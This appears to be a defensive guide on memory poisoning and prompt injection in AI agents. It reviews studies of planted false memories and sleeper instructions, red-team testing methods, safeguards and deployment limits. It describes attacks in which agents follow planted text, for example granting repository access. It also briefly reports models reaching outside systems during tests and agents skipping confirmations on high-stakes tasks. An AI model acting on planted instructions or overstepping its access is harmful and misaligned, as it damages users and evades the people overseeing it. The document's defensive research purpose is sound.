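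With any of these designs, a delayed attack has to pass three stages. The system must save the false entry, recall it in a later session, and act on it. Let W be the share of attempts in which the system saves the entry, R the share of saved entries that it recalls, and U the share of recalled entries that it acts on. Then:

overall success rate = W × R × U

### Measuring the three stages

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each stage separately. In their setup, the attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, can't see the user's memory, and takes no part in the later session.

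The researchers drew documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code, and made 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. Of the false memories, 500 were meant to change what the assistant says and 200 to change what it does with its tools. To test the later stages, the researchers mixed 400 of the false memories with genuine ones and opened new sessions without the original document. Half of the tasks in these sessions were related to the false memory.

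The table shows the results for agent actions on related tasks, using a separate memory manager. The last column multiplies the other three.

| Model | Saved | Recalled | Acted on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% |
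| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |

For GPT-5.5, the calculation is 0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.35. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it is 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.03. Multiplying averages gives only an approximate rate, because the entries that are easiest to plant may not be the ones a model is most likely to act on. Pulipaka and colleagues' own combined rates for related agent tasks run from 3.0% to 66.0%, close to the range in the table.

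Because the rates multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. If false entries had reached memory as rarely with GPT-5.5 as with Claude, GPT-5.5's overall rate would have fallen from 35% to about 4%, even with the same rates of recall and use. Most of Claude's advantage came from false entries reaching its memory less often. When the software recalled a false entry, Claude still acted on it 60% of the time. A company that moves an existing memory store to a more resistant model therefore can't count on the new model to ignore false entries saved by the old one.

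Unrelated tasks rarely trigger the attack. For GPT-5.5, the manager recalled the false entry in 13% of unrelated agent tasks, and the model acted on it in 13% of the cases where it was present, for a combined rate of 0.465 × 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 0.8%. All the combined rates that Pulipaka and colleagues report for such tasks are 5% or less. The attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask for later, but common requests such as booking a meeting or paying a bill are easy to guess.

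These rates also cover only one later task, and a saved entry gets another chance with each related task. GPT-5.5 recalls and uses a saved entry about 76% of the time (0.96 × 0.79). If each task were independent, the overall success rate after n related tasks would be:

0.465 × (1 − 0.24ⁿ)

The total is 35% after one task, 44% after two and 46% after three, so it soon approaches the share of false entries that the system saved. A defence that makes the system somewhat less likely to recall or use false entries may only delay the harm, so it matters more to keep them out or remove them quickly.

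How often GPT-5.5 saved false entries meant to change its actions depended heavily on the software around it. It saved 91.5% of them when it managed its own memory, about twice the rate with a separate manager. Its rate also dropped when the researchers put it in setups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the type of memory made little difference (6.5% against 5.5%).

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. These aren't typical success rates, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, but they show that such attacks can work on real products.

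### Stored instructions, questions and false facts

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Sleeper Attack" for any attack that plants something in one interaction and takes effect in a later one. The paper classifies these attacks by what the attacker stores and where. The attacker can store a dormant instruction, an instruction that makes the agent first ask the user for missing details, or a false fact. Any of these can be stored in the history of a continuing conversation, in memory, or in a skill, which is a reusable procedure that the agent consults and updates.

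The study tested seven models on 1,896 cases built with simulated tools. The table gives average attack success rates with one later request. The first results column is for an attack that must succeed within a single request.

| What the attacker plants | Single request | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction to ask the user for details first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
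| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

A model that resists ordinary prompt injection may still be vulnerable through its memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a planted instruction in 6.2% of cases within a single request, but in 92.6% of cases after the instruction had become part of a skill.

False facts worked best on average, probably because the agent doesn't have to accept any new instruction. In one simulated case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent called the right tool but used a product number the attacker had supplied, so it removed the wrong item. A monitor that compares each action with the user's request could easily approve that call.

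Software with approval screens shouldn't treat a user's answer to an agent's question as permission to act. In one attack that asked for details, a user asked an agent to find a coffee shop, and the agent first requested the names of a private code repository and a collaborator. It gave the collaborator access to the repository and then listed the coffee shops. The user had provided the names but had never approved the change in access.

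Some attacks that failed at first succeeded later. Li and colleagues took cases where the model had saved the planted text without acting on it, and made another request in a new session. For text that Qwen3.5-Plus had saved to memory, the success rate rose from 41.0% to 85.6% for dormant instructions and from 60.7% to 94.3% for false facts. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied memory entries that a single email can plant and that stay inactive until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as money or health. Some still worked after 100 ordinary sessions.

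Two researchers from the universities of Regina and Calgary followed 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, and one of them describes the study in Stuff. The attacks included chains of poisoned entries, rewritten policies, hidden triggers and slow drift. Those that used hidden triggers or slow drift could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked suspicious at one stage and less so at the next, before the harm occurred, so defenders shouldn't clear an agent just because the warning signs have faded. The article gives no success rates for the attacks.

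### Why the choice of memory system matters

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five open-source memory systems in *MemoryDojo*. They planted hostile text, in a different version for each system, in one tool result during the first session, then had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna carry out a series of ordinary tasks. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the agent's memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations.

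| Memory system | False entry saved | Later tasks that recalled it | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | Acted on it, with a long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Graphiti saved the hostile text every time but recalled it much less often than the others. Its search returns facts about how people and things are related. In one case that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts left out the instruction, although Graphiti had stored the full original text. Graphiti also had the lowest rate on three other models.

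The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because the tasks in the long-history test came from four different workplaces and many were unrelated to the attack. But rates also fell for every system when the researchers added a long history to that same mixture of tasks. An agent is less likely to recall the false entry when its memory holds more genuine ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found a similar effect on older models. A new user with an almost empty memory is probably at greater risk than an established one.

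Even so, a long history isn't a reliable defence. With Memora, the agent acted on the false entry in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of the task sequences.

False entries also multiply, because when an agent acts on one, the record of that session goes into memory and may contain the same instruction. With the A-MEM memory system, 63% of the later sessions that recalled hostile text received at least one entry that the system had written or altered after the original attack. Several matching entries can look like an established habit of the user's, and deleting the first leaves the others in place.

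### What companies have tried to plant

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to use assistants' memories for advertising. Their websites offered a button for summarising a page with AI. Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a message already filled in, which asked it to summarise the page and to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Over 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such messages from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses. Free tools for making the buttons were available.

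These figures count only attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether anyone received a biased recommendation as a result. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases nobody could reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The report is good evidence that ordinary companies think an assistant's memory is worth influencing, but weak evidence that they have succeeded.

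Pre-filled messages arrive as the user's own, like text that a user pastes into a request, so provenance checks would wrongly mark them as trusted. Software should treat pre-filled text as untrusted until the user has read and confirmed it.

### Choosing safeguards

A defender can act at each of the three stages and also prepare to clean up afterwards. The evidence is stronger for some of these measures than for others.

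| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Restrict what the agent may save | Tested, partly against adaptive attacks |
| Record where each entry came from | Warning labels and trust scores tested; strict software rules for memory advised |
| Show the user each new entry | Advised |
| Make entries expire | Tested only in combination with other measures |
| Recheck before consequential actions | Small or indirect tests |
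| Restore an earlier memory after an incident | Advised |

**Restricting what the agent may save.** The easiest method is to instruct the model not to save anything that outside content asks it to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several such prompts on models that manage their own memory. An automatically refined prompt stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from saving any false memories meant to change what the assistant says, even under an adaptive attack. On Kimi K2.6, it cut the rate of saving these memories from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an adaptive attack raised the rate to 64.6%.

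A refined prompt, combined with markers around outside text, kept the attack success rate on Kimi at or below 3.4% for both attacks. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same combination still let through 68.2% of the original attacks. A developer therefore has to test a prompt on the model that will use it and test again after changing models. The refined prompt didn't stop the models from saving memories when users asked them to, so it appears to reduce their usefulness only slightly.

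A separate monitor can also check each proposed memory entry before the software saves it. Li and colleagues tested an earlier version of Liu and colleagues' AgentDoG as a monitor for both tool results and new entries. The average attack success rate across four models fell from 31.8% to 16.4%. Too many attacks still succeeded for the monitor to be relied on, and the attacks weren't adapted to it.

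Changing the memory system may work better. Piet and colleagues tested four such defences, which cut attack success to as little as 0–5%, but how much they reduced the agent's usefulness varied widely with the task. The meeting assistant would lose little if ordinary software let it save only preferences the user had stated or confirmed. A research assistant couldn't work under that rule because its job is to remember what it reads.

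No check made when an agent saves a memory can catch every attack. The 1,227 test cases in *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) include entries that do harm only when the agent recalls them together or when a later event triggers them. A filter that examines one entry at a time is unlikely to reject these.

Every memory entry should record its source, its date and the session that produced it. If a model merges several entries into a summary, the summary should take the lowest trust level among them, as in FIDES. Otherwise a stranger's claim can end up looking like a trustworthy fact about the user.

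Telling the model where a stored entry came from reduces contamination but doesn't reliably prevent it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* reports a test in which a warning that stored text came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The foundation calls this a large improvement but a terrible security boundary. A stricter rule would have ordinary software refuse to take a recipient or an account number from an untrusted entry. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording where entries come from, but the benefit of such a strict rule for memory still needs to be measured. Developers should also keep recalled text out of the system prompt, so that storing text doesn't give it more authority.

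**Showing the user each new entry.** Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Few people are likely to do this often, so a notice when each entry is saved seems more useful, while the user still remembers what they were doing. The notice should name the source, since users can more easily reject "You like to copy in an outside address" if they see that it came from a stranger's email. To limit approval fatigue, the assistant should ask for confirmation only when an entry could affect payments, recipients or permissions. We don't know whether real users would catch false entries this way.

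**Making entries expire.** An expiry date limits how many later tasks a false entry can reach. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested a system that combined trust scores and filters for suspicious patterns with lower weight for older entries. The trust threshold was hard to set, because the system rejected every entry if it was too strict and missed subtle attacks if it was too loose. An attack can also succeed on the next related task, before the false entry expires. Copies would normally start with a new date, so each should instead inherit the date of the entry it came from.

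An agent should recheck what it remembers before taking a consequential action. Before paying a supplier, for example, it should take the account number from an approved list, even if it remembers one. Some evidence suggests that live information can override a false memory. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project with small models, Arora and Menon found that the software recalled the false entry in 96.5% of episodes, but the assistant often still gave the correct value because it had looked it up with a tool. That result depends on having a trustworthy source to check, which may not exist for a personal preference.

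A defence can also check memories as the agent recalls them. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates how much each recalled entry would change the agent's behaviour and rewrites risky entries before the agent acts. Removing each entry in turn, rerunning the task and comparing the results would measure this directly, but 20 recalled entries would require 20 extra runs, so a practical system needs a faster estimate.

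A saved preference should never remove an approval step, even if the user really expressed it. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) studied six leading models with no attacker involved. After users asked the agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents remembered the request and later skipped confirmation and verification in simulated high-stakes tasks. This happened partly because they saved the request too broadly and partly because they later applied it too broadly. If ordinary software decides which actions need approval, neither mistake can remove the requirement.

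**Restoring an earlier memory after an incident.** Deleting the email that started an attack doesn't remove what the agent saved from it. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records of successful past work, which agents imitated until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory store. The survey of memory security recommends keeping versions of the memory so operators can restore an earlier state.

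An operator who discovers a false entry should first stop the agent from saving or recalling anything, then use the provenance records to find when the entry arrived. The operator should then restore the last version saved before that date and put back later entries only if they have a trusted source and don't derive from the false one. Without provenance records, the operator may have to discard everything the agent learned after the attack, or clear the whole memory if nobody knows when the attack happened.

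The clean-up also has to cover more than the memory store. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) lists five places where hostile influence can survive: the current conversation, long-term memory, skills the agent has written, ordinary files, and scheduled jobs. In one example, an email becomes a note in memory, which later leads to a scheduled job. Restoring the memory would remove the note, but the job would still run.

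## Testing the defended agent and deciding whether to deploy it

Researchers have mostly tested these defences separately, on benchmarks chosen by each defence's designers. If a company builds several of them into a meeting assistant, nobody has tested that combination, and attacks can get through gaps between the defences. For example, a scheduled job might call tools without going through the permission check. The company has to test the finished product before deciding which tasks to trust it with.

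There is still little official guidance on such tests. In a notice of 8 January, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the standards agency NIST, asked outsiders how they measure and improve the security of agents. The most practical official document is CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes experiments from January 2025, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute.

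### Describing the attacker

A test should start with a written description of the attacker, because every later choice depends on it. For the meeting assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who can email the user, knows which product the user has but not what is in the mailbox, can send 200 messages before anyone notices, and wants the user's calendar. If customers use the agent directly, a malicious customer needs a separate description and tests.

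The description determines where testers may put hostile text. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan put it only in places that any malicious outsider could reasonably reach. Planting text in the system prompt would test an attack that an outsider normally can't carry out.

The benchmark also determines which attacker goals are tested. CAISI found that AgentDojo lacked some of the most serious ones, so it added three: running a program from an untrusted address, sending a user's data in bulk to a stranger, and sending phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, frequently followed malicious instructions of all three kinds.

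CAISI then compared five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by goal. One of the goals with a high success rate was running a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. A company that looked only at the average would miss this, so testers should report each goal's success rate separately.

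### Giving testers room to adapt

CAISI's best-known result shows how much a static test can miss. The strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases, but the best new attack that testers at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded in 81%. They developed the attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on other office tasks, so the 81% doesn't come from tailoring an attack to one request. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three workplaces. The model is now very old, but the method is still worth copying, because a real attacker won't know exactly what the user will ask.

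CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers its later work with the UK institute on the Gray Swan competition, in which people successfully attacked all 13 models. CAISI helped design the analysis and is receiving attack data for its future tests. *Insights* also mentions CAISI's own evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which attackers could hijack more easily than leading US models. They sometimes sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details.

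A company needs testers who have attacked agents before and who didn't build the defences. They should know how the defences work, since keeping the design secret offers only limited protection. The company and the testers should agree in advance on a budget of working hours and attempts per scenario, and on which model the testers may use to write attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) recommends reporting the attack success rate at each budget instead of a single number. If the testers are still finding new attacks that work when the budget runs out, the test has not found the limit of what an attacker could do.

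The test needs fake accounts, made-up data and no route to anyone else's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those tests measured hacking ability, but an email agent under attack can also take actions its testers didn't plan.

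### Testing the whole product

A model's score can be very different from the score of the product built on it. For its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested several models in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The models ran inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, first without safeguards and then with a setting called auto mode. Auto mode screens what the agent reads and has a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. These results are for models that reason before answering:

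| Model | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Every customer of the product gets at least some safeguards, so the second column, where the choice of model seems to make no difference, is closer to what customers experience. But a company that rents Mythos 5 and builds its own agent starts from the first column, and those results alone would be reason to reject the model as a browser agent.

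Even with zero failures in 129 scenarios, the true share of scenarios that attackers could break might be as high as 3/129, or about 2.3%, if the scenarios were a random sample of what users face. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't state whether the attackers could revise their work after auto mode had blocked it. It also doesn't report, alongside these figures, how much legitimate work auto mode blocked.

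Safeguards don't always help this much. In a separate coding test with 200 attempts per scenario, screening incoming text cut the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded against Opus 5 from 13 of 40 to 4. On Mythos 5 the number rose from 8 to 11, probably by chance. The setting also matters. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but often succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen.

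A whole-product test shows whether the agent fails, but not why. To find the cause, testers have to change one thing at a time. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, applies a method of this kind to 14 models. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) keeps the same 20 scenarios, agent software and scoring rule, and varies where the hostile text appears in the series of tool results, how the text is framed, how many turns the agent gets and which family of models it runs on. If the success rate changes when only one of these factors does, that factor is the likely cause.

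A company can check what each defence contributes by running every scenario with all the defences on, then with one off at a time. If turning a defence off changes nothing, that defence may be redundant, or the test may not include the attacks it was meant to stop.

Testers should also run every scenario without the hostile text, to see whether the agent takes the harmful action anyway. They should record whether the agent read the hostile text, because an agent that never opened an email containing it hasn't resisted it. For this reason, Anthropic counted only the attacks each model encountered in its browser test for Opus 4.5. A language model judged the results of that test and sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened. The newer browser test uses ordinary code to check results. Scoring code needs checking too, and CAISI had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios.

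### Slow attacks, ordinary work and later changes

Most of the tests above would miss slow-burn manipulation. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* test, for example, the agent could complete each attacker's goal in a single turn. A company therefore has to add its own tests with long conversations, chains of permitted actions, and tasks whose goal shifts a little at each step. The scorer should check the state of the mailbox, files and accounts at the end of the session.

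Tests of the agent's memory need at least two sessions. In the first, the agent reads hostile text meant to plant a false entry in its memory while doing an ordinary task. The testers then remove that text, run some normal sessions, and ask for something related to the false entry. They should record separately whether the agent saved the entry, recalled it and acted on it, because each failure needs a different fix. These tests are worth running with both a nearly empty memory and a full one.

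To measure utility, the company should collect legitimate tasks from the agent's intended users and run each one several times with the defences on and several times with them off. Some tasks should involve emails that contain legitimate requests, such as Dana's request to invite Priya, because a filter is most likely to remove these by mistake. The company can then count the tasks completed, tasks wrongly blocked and approvals requested. Frequent wrong blocks or approval requests can make an agent unusable even if it eventually completes most tasks.

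The company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, a tool or a permission, because even a small change can affect how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's coding test, turning off extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers, raised the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44%. In the browser test without safeguards, turning it off lowered the share from 31.5% to 17.8%. The effect of changing models is also hard to predict. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks best in the browser test, but attacks on it succeeded more often than attacks on Opus 5 when the agent worked through a computer's screen. A full test after every change would be expensive, so a company could run a short, fixed set of tests each time and bring back the human testers after larger changes and at regular intervals.

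### What repeated attempts add up to

Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker gets more attempts. Against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, they succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Willison (2025) reports these figures in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, taking them from a chart in Anthropic's launch announcement.

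Narisetty and colleagues attribute these numbers to a test of hostile text in coding tasks, but that seems to be a mistake. Anthropic's system card gives much lower rates for that test, 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200 when the model used extended thinking. The higher figures probably come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, for which the card reports results at one, ten and a hundred attempts. The chart's title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", which fits the combined version of that benchmark. That version includes jailbreaks and attacks typed by the user as well as text planted by third parties.

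If every attempt independently had the same 4.7% chance of success, about 38% of cases would be broken after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Differences between cases could fully explain why the chart shows lower rates. If 37% of cases are unbreakable and each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance of success, the rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly matching the chart. But the chart fits nearly as well if 45% of cases are very hard to break rather than unbreakable, with a 0.2% chance per attempt, and the rest have an 8.3% chance.

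| Attempts | Reported | Same chance in every case | 37% of cases unbreakable | 45% of cases very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Not reported | 100% | 63% | 94% |

Nobody should extrapolate from the chart. Two explanations that agree closely up to a hundred attempts give 63% and 94% after a thousand (last row).

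The attempts may also depend on one another. If ten attacks are variations on one idea, a model that resists the first will probably resist the other nine, so the ten amount to only one or two separate attempts. This too would slow the rise, and averages alone can't separate this effect from differences between cases. A company running its own test can learn more by keeping separate results for each case and kind of attack. If a hundred similar attacks fail on a case, the next step is to try a different kind.

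CAISI found the same pattern in its test of five goals. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have been nearly 100%. Only the model's response varied between attempts, so an attacker can gain a lot by resending the same message.

The 4.7% and 63.0% figures don't measure the rate of real-world harm. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, so they were stronger than typical hostile text. But they came from an existing collection, and Anthropic warns that a determined attacker with time to work on a model's specific weaknesses would probably do better. A "success" in this benchmark could also mean anything from a prohibited answer to an unauthorised payment.

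The harm also depends on things the benchmark doesn't measure:

harmful actions per year ≈ hostile messages read × success rate per message × share of harmful tool calls that nothing blocks

If attacks on the model succeed 4.7% of the time and action controls let through 5% of harmful calls, an agent that reads 500 hostile messages a year would take about one harmful action a year (500 × 0.047 × 0.05 ≈ 1.2). With the same success rate and controls, an agent that reads five hostile messages a year would take about one harmful action every 85 years.

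### Reading a published score

Suppose a company advertises that its email assistant "stops 99.5% of prompt injection attacks". The score comes from 40 scenarios with 50 attempts at each. Ten of the 2,000 attempts succeeded, in six scenarios.

| What to check | Details behind the invented score | What a buyer should make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 50 per scenario | Attackers failed in 99.5% of attempts but eventually got through in 15% of scenarios |
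| Attacker's knowledge | Attacks collected from other products in 2025 and never revised | This is a static test, so an adaptive attacker could do much better |
| Safeguards | All on, with a simulated user who refuses every suspicious request | Real users will approve some of those requests |
| Kind of goal | Sending a harmless email | The score gives little information about payments or deleted files |
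| Number of cases | 40 scenarios | The true share of breakable scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29% |

It would be fairer to advertise that old attacks succeeded in six of 40 email scenarios when the attacker had 50 tries. The buyer should still ask which version of the product the company tested and how many legitimate tasks that version completed with the same safeguards on.

The same applies to real scores. In the coding test of Opus 5, the attacking system succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third. It had trained against earlier models in the same scenarios, so it was well adapted to them but not to Opus 5.

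Comparisons between companies are harder still. Anthropic compared its models with others on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, developed with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. That should have favoured the competitors, so the tenfold gap is good evidence that Opus 5 resists these attacks better. OpenAI reported 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same number of attempts but a different selection of Gray Swan's attacks, so a difference of a few points between two models in separate tests means little.

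The choice of attacker can also bias a comparison. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had trained against Claude models before it attacked the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The report advises caution in comparing models because attacks developed on one company's models may work less well on another's. Replaying a task that a different model started can also make the tested model behave unexpectedly. Anthropic left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its direct comparison because people had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks.

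Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic has stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its recent models score at or near the maximum, so the results no longer distinguish between them. A near-perfect score on an old benchmark may only mean that the benchmark has become too easy.

### Deciding which tasks to allow

A company should decide whether to deploy an agent task by task, starting with the damage one successful attack could do, because it can set the maximum damage itself, while the attack success rate is uncertain and will change as attackers improve. Willison advises designing applications assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, concludes that users have to plan to contain the damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel take the same position.

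For the meeting assistant and similar agents, the decision might look like this:

| Decision | Tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run unattended | Draft replies, sort mail into folders, create meetings with guests from the user's address book | The user can easily undo a mistake, and no private data goes to a stranger |
| Narrow the permissions or ask for approval | Send mail to a new address, delete mail permanently, pay a supplier on an approved list | The harm is larger, but software can limit it or a person can check the details |
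| Wait | Pay accounts named only in emails, carry out any task on a list that strangers can edit, run downloaded programs on a computer with live passwords | One success could be very costly, and no trusted source settles what the agent should do |

Drafts and summaries belong in the first row only if people check important facts in them, such as bank details.

Permissions such as spending limits can make the deployment decision easier. Suppose an assistant may pay only approved suppliers, up to $200 at a time and $500 a day, and someone checks the payments every working morning. Even if an attacker controlled every decision the model made, the loss would be about $500 between two weekday checks and could reach $1,500 from Friday to Monday. These figures hold regardless of the attack success rate, as long as ordinary software enforces the limits correctly, so testers should try to get around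 the limits.

The company then uses the test results to decide whether a task stays in its row. If testers achieved a damaging goal even once, the company should remove the ability that made it possible until it has fixed the cause and tested the fix. If they never did, the number of test cases still limits what the company can conclude, so it makes sense to start with a small group of users and low limits. A task should also wait if the agent completes too few legitimate requests with its defences on, because users will push to have them switched off.

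### When an attack gets through

A company can't rely on users to report attacks, because participants in Gray Swan's competition hid a hijack from the user on every model. The software should therefore log every tool call with its exact arguments, where the important values came from, which rule allowed the call, and what the approval screen showed if a person approved it. It should also log everything the agent saves to memory, along with the current versions of the model, system prompt, tools and permissions. The agent must not be able to edit these logs. They will contain private data, so the company also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

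When someone discovers a successful attack, the order of the response matters:

1. Block every tool that sends or changes something, using ordinary software. Telling the model to stop isn't enough, because the attacker may control what it does.
2. Cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, which the attacker may have copied.
3. Pause scheduled jobs and stop the agent from reading or writing its memory.
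4. Save the logs before anyone restarts or cleans the system.
5. Find the hostile text and check which other users' agents have read it.
6. Reverse what can be reversed, such as recent payments, and tell the people whose data has left.

The company can then clean the agent's memory, files and jobs, add the attack and several variations to its tests, and restore the tools one at a time as the agent passes them. Blocking only the exact text that got through would leave the agent open to a reworded version.

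Staff should rehearse the shutdown before launch and time it. If an assistant reads 60 messages an hour and staff need half an hour to find someone authorized to switch it off, it will read another 30 messages while under the attacker's control.
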